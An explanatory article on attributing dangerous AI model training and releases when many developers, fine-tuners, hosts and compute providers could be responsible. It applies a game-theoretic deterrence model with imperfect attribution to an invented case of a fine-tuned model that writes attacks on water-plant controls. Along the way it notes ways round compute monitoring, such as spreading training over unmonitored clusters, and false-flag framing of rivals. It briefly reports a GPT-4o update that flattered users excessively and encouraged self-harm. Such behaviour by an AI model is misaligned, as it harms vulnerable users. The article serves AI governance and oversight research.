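# Attribution of dangerous AI projects and releases when many actors could be responsible

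## What has to be attributed, and to whom

Attribution means deciding, with a stated degree of confidence, who is responsible for an act. Governments attribute computer break-ins, and courts attribute pollution. In artificial intelligence, the act is usually training a dangerous system or releasing it to the public. Some proposals for controlling such systems rely on threatening to punish whoever builds or releases one, which works only if the punisher can tell who did it. This is often hard with AI because a system may pass through several companies and countries before it does harm.

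In an invented case, an anonymous account uploads a language model to a public download site in the United States. The model writes working attacks on the control systems of water plants for anyone who asks. A Canadian firm released the original version as an open-weight model, which means that anyone could download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and then run or alter it. Someone then fine-tuned it, or trained it further to change its behaviour, on chips in a Malaysian data centre rented through a reseller in Singapore. Investigators start with only the uploaded file and the account name.

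The Canadian firm is the base developer, the organisation that trained the original model. The unknown person or group who changed the model is the fine-tuner, and the changed model is a derivative. The American site is the host, a service that stores weights for download or runs models for others. The data centre's owner is the compute provider. The reseller sells the provider's compute to the fine-tuner, and may know little about them beyond a name and a payment. Each party is subject to a government, and the fine-tuner may live in a fifth country or work for its government. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm.

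### Four questions

In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau argued that asking who is responsible for something on the internet involves several questions that people treat as one. In one of their examples, thousands of hijacked computers flood a website with traffic. The site's defenders need the addresses of the attacking machines quickly to stop the flood, and an occasional mistake does little harm. The authorities need to identify a person to bring the organiser to justice, but they can take their time. Like the site's defenders, the host in the invented case can act before anyone identifies a person. It can delete the water-plant model on Monday afternoon without knowing who made it.

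It helps to separate four questions about a dangerous model: whether anything happened, which model was involved, who did it, and who should answer for it.

It can be hard to tell whether a dangerous model has been released at all. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had more than two million public ones by 2025, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), and a dangerous one looks like all the others until somebody runs it, asks it for attacks and checks that they work. Even then, the harm may be accidental. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lin has investigators first establish that a system misbehaved and then separate foul play from error. The same caution applies to AI models, because even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe before, as Casper and colleagues point out. For example,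 someone whose model helps attack water systems may have wanted a maintenance assistant for water engineers. The training examples, if investigators can get them, would be good evidence of intent, and so would the way the account advertised the model.

Investigators can try to identify the model by checking its weights and outputs for a fingerprint (a trait the model already has that also marks its descendants) or a watermark (a mark somebody put in on purpose). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, describes methods for telling whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another, and lists making identifying marks survive modification as an open problem. If the test succeeds, it leads to the Canadian firm, which did nothing that Monday. If the firm had kept its weights private, a match would have narrowed the suspects to the people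 who could have obtained a copy. But anyone could download the weights, so a match hardly shortens the list.

Identifying who did it requires different evidence, such as the host's login records, the reseller's invoices, the data centre's logs, or perhaps an informant. Lin separates finding the machine from finding the person who used it, and the first may not lead to the second. An internet address may belong to a computer that somebody else hijacked, and a login name may be stolen. In the invented case, investigators could trace the fine-tuning to a particular rack of chips in Malaysia and still not know who was responsible.

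Who should answer for a dangerous AI project or release is only partly a question of fact. Lin distinguishes "who did it?" from "who is to blame?" and illustrates the difference with a hypothetical. A Chinese citizen in Greece breaks into an American military computer. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer, and the officer had complained to the leader over dinner about the place where the computer is located. Someone who knew all of this could still plausibly blame Greece, China, the gang or Russia. The convention for warships is that a state answers for what its armed forces do, and if it claims that a captain acted alone, it has to prove it. Lin found it unclear how far that convention extends to computers. Where no convention applies, assigning blame is a matter of law, policy and politics. Liability rules exist to make such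 choices, and the water-plant model calls for one. The fine-tuner committed the act, but the Canadian firm published weights that anyone could alter, and the reseller may never have asked what its customer wanted the chips for.

### What a threat loses when the culprit is uncertain

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. The alternative is to make the act harder to carry out, which doesn't require identifying a culprit. The literature on deterrence by punishment starts from the idea that the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being correctly blamed, as *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts before presenting a formal model with many suspects.

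That product shrinks quickly. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the fine-tuner would gain $20 million from releasing the water-plant model and that the penalty is $100 million. If blame were certain, releasing it would make no financial sense. Now suppose that the authorities have an 80% chance of noticing the release and, if they notice it, a 20% chance of punishing the right party. The chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, so the expected penalty is $16 million, which is less than the gain. To deter the release, the authorities would have to raise the penalty above $125 million or their chance of punishing the right party above 25%.

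Wrongful blame weakens deterrence further, because it narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. Suppose the fine-tuner has a bad reputation and faces a 6% risk of being punished for somebody else's release even if it does nothing. Restraint then lowers its risk of punishment from 16% to 6%, which is worth only $10 million to it, and the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter it.

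Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes a defender can make, and they give a real case of each from the history of computer attacks.

A detection failure occurs when nobody notices that an act took place. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or saboteurs at home. In the invented case, the water-plant model sits on the host's site and no one tests it.

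A false alarm is the reverse, where the defender perceives an act that never took place. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. In fact, the Michigan Democratic Party had hired people to simulate such an attempt. An AI equivalent would be a rumour of a secret training run at a data centre that is actually running weather forecasts.

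Misidentification means blaming the wrong party for a real act. In 1998 American investigators first attributed break-ins at military networks to Iraq, and the US government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, which the attacks had passed through. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Misidentification can result from an honest mistake or from a false flag, an act disguised so that another party gets the blame. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a believable culprit because of its earlier hacking. A fine-tuner could similarly frame a rival by renting chips through a reseller the rival is known to use and copying the rival's file-naming habits.

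A defender can also suspect the right party but be too unsure to act, which leaves the attacker as well off as if no one had suspected it. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications and the plans of a Mars orbiter from American military networks. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but the hackers could have been Chinese civilians acting alone, or another country that had disguised the attack's origin. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) attributes the lack of retaliation to this doubt.

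### More suspects, fainter traces

The number of parties able to commit the act matters a lot, because most evidence does not single anyone out. Suppose investigators find a quirk in the code that the guilty party certainly has and that one innocent party in twenty shares. If there are four suspects, all equally likely beforehand, one who fits the clue is guilty with probability 1/(1 + 3 × 0.05), about 87%. With a hundred suspects, the same clue gives a probability of 1/(1 + 99 × 0.05), about 17%, because around five innocent parties will also fit it.

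The number of suspects depends on the act. Few organisations can train a leading model from scratch. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, listed 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4 or above, and they came from about a dozen developers. The list excludes fine-tuned variants, which anyone with a downloaded model, some chips and moderate skill can make. The best downloadable models are not far behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the average lag at four months in May 2026, and the lag in computer-attack skills at six to seven months in October. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in those skills. So an ability that only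 a few firms have in spring may be within reach of any competent fine-tuner by winter.

AI projects also leave less physical evidence than nuclear weapons do. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that a state that fired a nuclear weapon could not expect to get away with it, because satellites detect launches and laboratories analyse nuclear debris. The American defence official William Lynn said that a missile "comes with a return address". Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges covert AI research harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and it needs relatively few chips. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips supply. Scher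 knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need very large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, and the number of data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts at about 500. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of a Meta site in Ohio from satellite and aerial pictures, land-use maps and gas turbine permits.

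AI projects can therefore be detected, though there are ways around this kind of surveillance. A state might generate its own electricity out of sight, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce enough power. Developers might also learn to spread one large training run over many small clusters that nobody monitors, which *The Closing Window* (2026) treats as one of the main threats to any limit on training. And a photograph of a data centre shows how much computing goes on there, but not whose it is or what it is for. The Malaysian building in the invented case may be on every map, but the fine-tuner was one of many tenants, so finding the building would not be enough to identify them.

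### Projects and releases

On the Sunday before the upload, the water-plant model was still a project. Its weights were on rented chips, and the compute provider could have stopped the job if it had known what was running. A developer that keeps its weights private has similar control even after the public starts using the model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it can update the safety filters, monitor use, withdraw access or shut the system down. The developer loses these controls once others download the weights.

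Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. A host can still delete its copy. That stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but determined ones will find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

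Attribution therefore serves a different purpose before and after a release. Knowing who is running a secret project, and where, is enough for governments to prevent the harm. They could demand an inspection, have the chips cut off or, under some proposals, sabotage the data centre. But they would be acting in a hurry and without the weights, the only thing that could show what the project was making, and a mistake would harm someone innocent. After a release, investigators can test the weights for as long as they like, but their other evidence may not last. Lin notes that internet providers may keep the logs that link an address to a customer only briefly. If investigators do find the fine-tuner, punishment can influence people who are thinking of uploading another model, but it can't protect water plants from this one, because copies are already out.

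## A formal model of deterrence with many suspects

Punishing whoever uploaded the water-plant model deters the next fine-tuner only if that fine-tuner expects the authorities to identify it too. The chance of being identified depends partly on the evidence and partly on what others do. If one group is notorious for uploading dangerous models, a newcomer can hope that group will get the blame. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation. They had computer attacks in mind, but the mathematics isn't specific to computers, and they mention pollution and insurgency as other uses.

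### How the game works

The game has several possible attackers and one defender. Chance may give one attacker an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence about what happened, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. One signal means "business as usual", and the defender never punishes anyone after seeing it. Every other signal is at least as likely after an attack by any given suspect as when nobody has attacked.

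Each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from an attack, and the defender privately knows how much it would gain from punishing the culprit. Punishment might interrupt an ongoing attack, build a reputation that prevents later ones, or satisfy a wish for revenge. Baliga and colleagues assume that these gains never make up for the harm of being attacked, and that punishing an innocent party always leaves the defender worse off.

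The same symbols can describe a ban on training or releasing some kind of AI model.

| Symbol | Meaning in the game | Counterpart for a forbidden AI model |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of possible attackers | Developers or fine-tuners able to make the model |
| γ | Chance that one of them gets an opportunity to attack | Chance that somebody is in a position to train or release it |
| p_i | Chance that suspect i attacks, given the opportunity | Chance that i goes ahead |
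| s | The signal | Login records, invoices, a match with a known model |
| π_i^s | Chance of signal s if i attacked | Chance of that evidence if i made the model |
| π_0^s | Chance of signal s if nobody attacked | Chance that harmless work produces the same evidence |
| β_i^s | Defender's belief, after seeing s, that i is guilty | The same |
| r_i^s | Chance that the defender punishes i after seeing s | Chance of sanctions, prosecution or sabotage |
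| x_i | What i gains from attacking, where the punishment costs it 1 | Profit or power from the forbidden model |
| y_i | What the defender gains from punishing a guilty i, where punishing an innocent party costs it 1 | The same |

The defender's belief follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence:

β_i^s = γp_iπ_i^s / (nπ_0^s + γΣ_j p_j(π_j^s − π_0^s))

Σ_j means the sum over all suspects. The numerator measures how often i attacks and the defender sees signal s, and the denominator measures how often the defender sees s for any reason, including false alarms.

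A made-up example with counts makes the formula easier to follow. Suppose only two groups, Alder and Birch, could release a forbidden model, and the game runs for 2,000 rounds. In half of the rounds, one of them gets an opportunity to do so, and each gets 500 opportunities in total. Alder releases the model 200 times and Birch 100 times. The evidence, a set of files named in Alder's usual style, appears after 60% of Alder's releases (120 rounds) and 10% of Birch's (10 rounds). It also appears in 5% of the 1,700 rounds without a release (85 rounds), because a harmless upload looked dangerous. The government therefore sees this evidence 215 times, and Alder is guilty in 120 of those cases, or 56%. Without the false alarms, the figure would be 120 out of 130, or 92%. A false-alarm rate of only 5% lowers the figure this much because most rounds contain no release.

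Whether 56% is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. The defender gains y_i from punishing suspect i but loses 1 if i is innocent, which has probability 1 − β_i^s. So it punishes i when y_i exceeds 1 − β_i^s, or equivalently when its belief that i is guilty, β_i^s, exceeds a retaliation threshold of 1 − y_i. If y_i is 0.25, the government needs to be more than 75% sure, so it would leave Alder alone at 56% and punish it at 92%. Baliga and colleagues note that if y_i is always below one half, the defender never punishes two suspects for the same act, since it can't think each of them more than 50% likely to be guilty.

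A suspect compares its gain with the extra risk of punishment that attacking would bring. It attacks when x_i is above this cutoff:

x_i* = Σ_s(π_i^s − π_0^s)r_i^s

If the government punishes Alder whenever it sees files in Alder's style, and only then, releasing a model raises Alder's risk of punishment from 5% to 60%. The cutoff is 0.55, so Alder releases the model only when it would gain more than 55% of what it would lose from being punished.

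This sum leaves out the 10% chance that one of Birch's releases will look like Alder's work. Alder may well suffer for something Birch did, but that risk gives it no reason to hold back when its own opportunity comes, because holding back wouldn't reduce it. In this model, only false alarms weaken Alder's reason to hold back, because no two suspects have an opportunity in the same round.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive suspect

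The main result is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others do too. Suppose Birch starts to release more models. Whenever the government finds a forbidden model, it now has more reason to suspect Birch and less reason to suspect Alder. It punishes Alder less often on the same evidence, so Alder's cutoff falls and Alder goes ahead with releases it would previously have thought too risky. Alder's extra releases in turn make Birch look a little less suspicious, which encourages Birch to release even more.

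Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that when one party does more of something, the others want to do more of it too. It is surprising here because the attackers have no stake in one another's success. Alder gains only cover from Birch's releases. Likewise, when Birch holds back, Alder is more exposed and holds back too. A defender that becomes more willing to punish can therefore expect fewer attacks from everybody.

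The result holds even though more attacks by Birch could leave Alder with more punishment overall, since the government would have more occasions to blame Alder by mistake. Alder's decision depends on how likely it is to be punished after a release of its own, and that likelihood has fallen.

Baliga and colleagues prove that their game has only one equilibrium, meaning only one set of attack rates and punishments at which no party would want to change its behaviour. The game therefore cannot have both a calm equilibrium, in which everybody holds back and is easy to identify, and a violent one, in which everybody attacks and is hard to identify. Economic models of crime waves, by contrast, often have two possible outcomes. More crime stretches the police, which makes crime safer, so the same city could settle at a low crime rate or a high one.

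The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were both a calm equilibrium and a violent one, and take the suspect whose attack rate rises by the largest factor from the calm one to the violent one. Suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the rest, so after any given signal the defender suspects this one at least as much as in the calm equilibrium, and punishes it at least as often. It therefore has no reason to attack more, which contradicts the assumption that it does.

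If Alder and Birch both double their releases over the 2,000 rounds, files in Alder's style turn up after 240 of Alder's releases and 20 of Birch's. The rounds without a release fall to 1,400, and the false alarms to 70. Alder is now guilty in 240 of the 330 cases where such files turn up, so the government's belief that Alder is guilty rises from 56% to 73%. Twice as many crimes would leave police officers less time to investigate each one, but here a general increase in releases makes every suspect look guiltier. A change in what the suspects expect of one another can't by itself start a wave of attacks in this game.

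Baliga and colleagues explain why a defender can't deter attacks by watching only the worst offender. If the government assumed that every forbidden model came from Birch, Alder could release as many as it liked without risk. In equilibrium, a suspect with a weak appetite for attacking attacks more than that appetite alone would suggest, because others may be blamed. A suspect with a strong appetite faces more punishment and attacks only when the gain is larger, so the difference in how often the two attack narrows. The proof covers cases where the evidence is equally good against every suspect, since one that is hard to detect might attack more for that reason alone.

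They apply the argument to American policy. The 2018 National Defense Strategy proposed focusing on states that could pose a strategic threat to the country, particularly China and Russia. Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against those two, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity". A regulator that responds to every dangerous upload by raiding the same notorious group would likewise give other groups impunity.

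### What nine-to-one evidence is worth

Two more made-up examples, neither from Baliga and colleagues, show how easily a threat can fail even when the evidence is fairly good. In both, there are no false alarms, and investigators find a quirk in the uploaded code that is nine times as likely if Alder is guilty as if any other given suspect is. The government wants to be at least 75% sure of a group's guilt before punishing it, which amounts to thinking that punishing an innocent group does three times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good.

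Suppose there are n suspects, all equally likely to release a model. The attack rates then cancel out of the formula, and the belief that Alder is guilty is 9/(9 + n − 1). This belief is 0.9 with two suspects, exactly 0.75 with four and 0.69 with five, so Alder escapes punishment when there are five or more suspects. The belief falls to 0.5 with ten suspects and 0.16 with fifty.

Forensic scientists know this calculation as the island problem. Someone on an island has committed a crime, the culprit has a certain trait, and a randomly chosen islander has it too. *Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2012) gives the chance that this islander is the culprit as 1/(1 + Np), where N is the number of other islanders and p is the chance that each of them has the trait. Setting N to n − 1 and p to 1/9 gives 9/(9 + n − 1) again.

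The problem grew out of a Californian criminal case of the 1960s. The prosecution estimated that one couple in twelve million would match the witnesses' description of the culprits, and the jury convicted a couple who matched it. A higher court threw out the verdict, essentially because the statistical reasoning was flawed. If twelve million other couples could have committed the crime, the formula would have put the chance of guilt at one half, since one innocent couple would probably match as well.

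Slooten and Meester argue that a forensic laboratory can report how much likelier the evidence is if the suspect is guilty, but the court must judge how likely guilt was beforehand. They doubt that a court could accept a calculation in which everybody on the island starts out equally suspect. A government judging an AI release would face the same difficulty. Its engineers could report that the evidence is nine times likelier if a particular group is responsible, but somebody else would have to estimate how many groups could have done it and how often each of them does such things.

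Now suppose Alder and Birch are the only suspects, but Birch releases models more often. The belief that Alder is guilty becomes 9p_A/(9p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are their rates of release. When Birch's rate is three times Alder's, the belief is 9/12, or exactly 0.75. If Birch's rate is any higher relative to Alder's, Alder escapes punishment, even though the quirk in the code still points to it. For example, if Birch takes 40% of its opportunities and Alder takes 10%, the belief is 0.69.

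Alder can exploit this only up to a point. If Birch stays at 40%, Alder can raise its own rate to about 13% before the belief returns to 0.75 and the government starts punishing Alder again. If Birch goes up to 60%, Alder's limit rises to 20%. The limit grows in proportion to Birch's rate, even if Birch does nothing to help Alder.

### Does the government know who the suspects are?

Baliga and colleagues assume a fixed list of attackers. Governments can come close to having one for a large model trained from scratch, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 operations covers about a dozen developers. With twelve equally likely suspects, nine-to-one evidence against one of them gives a belief of only 0.45 that it is responsible, but thirty-three-to-one evidence would give 0.75. A good informant or a set of data-centre logs could plausibly provide evidence that strong.

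The list has gaps, however. Epoch AI compiled it from recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, so a secret project wouldn't appear on it. Epoch AI also couldn't tell which side of the line 22 models fell on. The chips for a secret project could come from outside the well-known laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

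The list of suspects will probably also get longer. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these may come from the same few developers, so the number of suspects should grow more slowly than the number of models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence between states, predicts that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. The list of suspects for training would then start to resemble the one for fine-tuning.

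The list of possible suspects is already very long. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users in 2025. According to its later report on open models, quoted by Constellation Research, the site had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and users added roughly 180 to 210 more a day in the first seven months of 2026. Most of these users would never make a dangerous model, and many couldn't. But even if only ten thousand accounts were equally plausible suspects, the government could be 75% sure that a particular account was responsible only with evidence about thirty thousand times more likely to appear if that account was responsible than if it wasn't. A login record or a payment might be that strong, but a habit of naming files in a certain way is not.

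Clues in the model itself may also be weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation treats the innocent suspects' traits as independent of the culprit's. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that family trees span many generations and that models in the same family resemble each other significantly. If the culprit started from a Qwen model, other suspects' Qwen fine-tunes are more likely than average to share any quirk the investigators find. Slooten and Meester show how to correct for this correlation, and the correction lowers the probability that the matching suspect is guilty.

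A harder problem is that the government may not know whether its list of suspects is complete. In the example with two equally active suspects and a belief of 0.9, suppose the culprit could also be someone unknown to the government, and that the quirk is as likely for unknown actors as for Birch. If the unknown actors together were twice as likely as Birch to have released a model, the belief in Alder's guilt would drop to 9/12, exactly the threshold. It is hard to see how a government would choose between "twice as likely" and "half as likely" for people it doesn't know exist.

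In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) says the model of Baliga and colleagues assumes a known set of players, and studies what happens when nobody knows the set. An agent has located another that it believes it could damage, and must choose whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Dam asks how confident the agent must be that no unseen party will interfere before it can rely on the choice that would be best without such a party. In an example with a known aggressor, striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the chance of interference is at most 44.5% over two further steps, or at most 3.9% over two hundred. These figures don't carry over to AI, because Dam's game is about survival, the unseen parties may help as well as harm, and nobody has to work out who committed a past act. But they are a reason not to consider only the suspects one can see, especially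 over long periods.

### Willingness to punish and knowledge of the evidence

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knew the culprit for certain would want to punish it. This is easy to believe if the culprit is an anonymous fine-tuner, but less obvious if it is a nuclear power or an ally that supplies the defender with chips, because punishment could do the defender more harm than good. If so, y_i is negative, and the defender wouldn't punish even with perfect evidence.

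The defender must also still be able to punish. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to artificial general intelligence, contrasts that race with a nuclear standoff. A country that launches a nuclear first strike risks retaliation from the other side's surviving weapons, and the more damage they would do, the more it must stand to gain to justify the strike. In the paper's account, the winner of the AI race would dominate the loser in every domain and have no retaliation to fear. This depends on the winner keeping control of its system and having a nearly total lead. If both conditions hold, the loser could not carry out a threat to punish the winner afterwards, even if it were certain of the winner's guilt.

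Governments could avoid this by acting while the project is still under way. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a proposal under which states would sabotage one another's attempts to build superintelligence. Stopping a project in time is worth more to the defender than punishing a finished one, so y_i rises and the belief the defender requires falls. But if the danger seems great enough, a government might sabotage every site it has doubts about, including innocent ones. Baliga and colleagues rule this out by assumption, but under their formula, a suspect that expects the same punishment whatever the evidence has a cutoff of zero, so the threat gives it no reason to stay innocent. The sabotage might still delay dangerous projects, but it would no longer deter anyone from starting them.

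The suspects in the model also know how good the defender's evidence is, though not which signal the defender will see. Baliga and colleagues think the same effects would appear if attackers knew the quality of the evidence only imperfectly. In AI, suspects can judge some kinds of evidence better than others. Anyone can read a published method for tracing a model to its origin and test it on their own model before uploading the model, but nobody outside a government knows how many informants it has. If Alder underestimates the evidence, it releases the model and gets caught, so the threat has failed to deter it even though the attribution was successful.

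The government might try to correct such mistakes by announcing what it can do. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) studies a game with one attacker and a defender that can advertise its ability to retaliate, although the attacker can't check the claim. In some equilibria the advertising deters the attacker. This result concerns the ability to retaliate, but a claim to have good evidence raises a similar problem, since the government would want suspects to believe it whether or not it was true.

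### Races, and defenders who are also suspects

In the model, a suspect's gain from attacking doesn't depend on whether other suspects attack. This is roughly right for two criminals with different targets, but wrong for two states that each fear the other will build a decisive system first, because a rival's project makes one's own more attractive. Racing therefore gives a state a direct reason to follow a rival, in addition to the indirect one that Baliga and colleagues found. Their proof that the equilibrium is unique also fails, because it requires that a suspect facing more punishment have no reason to attack more. A race could create such a reason, and the same two states might then settle into either mutual restraint or mutual cheating. For some releases, a rival's action could instead reduce the gain. For example, Alder would gain less from releasing a model that attacks water plants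 once Birch had published one.

The model also keeps attackers and defenders separate, whereas states in such a race would be judging one another's projects while running their own. Baliga and colleagues suggest that mistakes might spread in a game without that separation. If one country sabotages the wrong rival's data centre and the victim works out who did it, the victim may strike back. If the victim can't tell, it may not retaliate, and poor attribution would then keep the conflict from spreading.

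## When better evidence weakens deterrence, and who gets framed

A government that fears blaming the wrong party will want better evidence. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, whether better evidence makes the government's threats more effective depends on which aspect of the evidence improves. Some improvements lower every suspect's attack rate, but others can raise all of them.

If attack rates stayed the same, extra information would always help the defender by making its punishment more accurate. But suspects who learn how good the evidence is will change their behaviour, and the harm from that can outweigh the gain in accuracy. A government that improved its evidence in secret would avoid this problem.

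### Four improvements that always help

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. In the earlier example of Alder and Birch, Alder was guilty in only 120 of the 215 cases with files in its style. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, false alarms would drop from 85 to 17. Alder would then be guilty in 120 of 147 cases, or 82%, above the 75% the government required. Alder would also have more to gain from staying innocent.

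Detecting more attacks helps if the newly detected ones are as easy to attribute as the others. The defender's beliefs then depend only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, so doubling the detection rate has the same effect on them as halving the false-alarm rate.

It also helps if the newly detected attacks point clearly to the right culprit. Suppose the Stuxnet worm had contained a technical feature found only in American attacks. By learning to spot it, Iran could have caught attacks it was missing without any greater risk of blaming someone else. The United States would then have attacked less, and so would Iran's other adversaries, because Iran would have been less likely to blame the United States for their attacks.

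The last improvement on the list is counterintuitive, because a defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it and being unsure who did it. Baliga and colleagues return to the 1998 computer break-ins by teenagers that American investigators first blamed on Iraq. If the fear of repeating that mistake made the United States unwilling to respond to a real Iraqi attack, it would do better not to notice attacks by independent hackers, because it could then be surer that Iraq was behind the attacks it did notice. The hackers would gain nothing, because nobody was punishing them on such doubtful evidence anyway.

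By the same logic, a government could be surer of Alder's guilt if it never noticed the dangerous AI models that amateurs make in Alder's style. But this considers only deterrence. In the deterrence model, an attack does the same harm whether or not the defender notices it, whereas a host that finds a dangerous AI model can delete it and slow its spread. A regulator is therefore very unlikely to choose not to look for such models.

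### Better detection that blurs identity

Baliga and colleagues show how better detection can backfire with an invented conflict in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran punishes a country only if it is more than 75% sure of its guilt, and there are no false alarms. Over 900 rounds, each attacker gets 300 opportunities. At first, Israel takes four-fifths of its opportunities (240) and Saudi Arabia takes half (150). The paper's probabilities then give these numbers of attacks:

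| | Israeli-looking traces | Saudi-looking traces | Attacks Iran misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 160 Israeli, 50 Saudi | 50 Saudi | 80 Israeli, 50 Saudi |
| Just after it | 160 Israeli, 50 Saudi | 80 Israeli, 50 Saudi | 50 Saudi |
| Once both attackers have adjusted | 200 Israeli, 100 Saudi | 100 Israeli, 100 Saudi | 100 Saudi |

Before the improvement, Israel is guilty in 160 of the 210 cases with Israeli-looking traces, or 76%, so Iran punishes Israel in those cases. Saudi-looking traces come only from Saudi attacks, so Iran punishes Saudi Arabia when it finds them. Each attacker therefore passes up its less valuable opportunities to attack.

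Iran then learns to detect the 80 Israeli attacks it was missing, but they leave Saudi-looking traces. Saudi Arabia is now guilty in 50 of the 130 cases with such traces, or 38%, and Israel in the other 62%. Iran isn't sure enough to punish either, so Saudi Arabia can attack without risk and attacks at all 300 opportunities. This doubles the number of Saudi attacks with Israeli-looking traces to 100, which lowers Iran's confidence that Israel is guilty from 76% to 62%. Iran stops punishing Israel as well, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

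Iran now misses one attack in six instead of one in three, but it no longer punishes anyone, and the number of attacks rises from 390 to 600. Iran erred by moving Israeli attacks into a category of evidence for which it had been punishing Saudi Arabia. Something similar could happen if a host installed a scanner that caught every dangerous model Alder uploaded, including some that looked like Birch's work. The host could report a higher detection rate, but the government might no longer have a strong enough case against either group.

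### A conclusive clue and its absence

The other counterexample has only one suspect, North Korea, so it cannot hide among other suspects. The United States, the defender, retaliates if it is more than 50% sure that an attack took place. North Korea would gain one-third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation.

Suppose North Korea has 1,200 opportunities to attack and, in equilibrium, takes 300 of them. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears after 225 of these attacks, and also on 225 of the 900 occasions without an attack. When the United States sees such traffic, it is therefore 50% sure that North Korea attacked. This leaves it indifferent about retaliating, and it does so two-thirds of the time. An attack raises the chance of suspicious traffic from 25% to 75%, and so raises the chance of retaliation from one-sixth to one-half. That increase is just enough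 to offset what North Korea gains by attacking, so North Korea is indifferent too. More decisive behaviour by either side would be unstable. If North Korea never attacked, the United States would ignore the traffic, and if the United States always retaliated, North Korea would stop attacking.

American investigators now discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. They find it after 75 of the 225 attacks that come with suspicious traffic. That leaves 150 attacks with suspicious traffic but no snippet, against the same 225 false alarms, so without the snippet the United States is only 40% sure that North Korea attacked and would stop retaliating. The United States always retaliates when the snippet appears, but this isn't enough to deter North Korea, because the snippet appears after only a quarter of all attacks. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until suspicious traffic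 without the snippet is again as likely to mean an attack as a false alarm, which happens at 400 attacks, or a third of its opportunities.

The United States can now punish 100 attacks with certainty about the culprit, but it suffers 100 more attacks. Since punishing the culprit never makes up for an attack in this model, the snippet leaves the United States worse off. It could avoid this by treating attacks with and without the snippet alike, but once the snippet appeared, it would have no reason to hold back. They conclude that "pursuing too much certainty in attribution is usually a mistake", because a defender who is already fairly sure will punish anyway, while attacks without the snippet become harder to punish.

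If the snippet appeared after more than a third of attacks, certain retaliation for those attacks alone would outweigh what North Korea gains from attacking, and it would stop. A conclusive clue is therefore most likely to backfire when it appears infrequently. An AI example could be a mark that Alder's private training software leaves in a quarter of its models. A model in Alder's style without the mark would look less like Alder's work than it did before anyone knew about the mark.

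### The suspect most worth imitating

Baliga and colleagues extend their model to false flags by letting one attacker imitate others. All else being equal, this attacker more often imitates suspects that are aggressive or easy to detect, identify or mimic.

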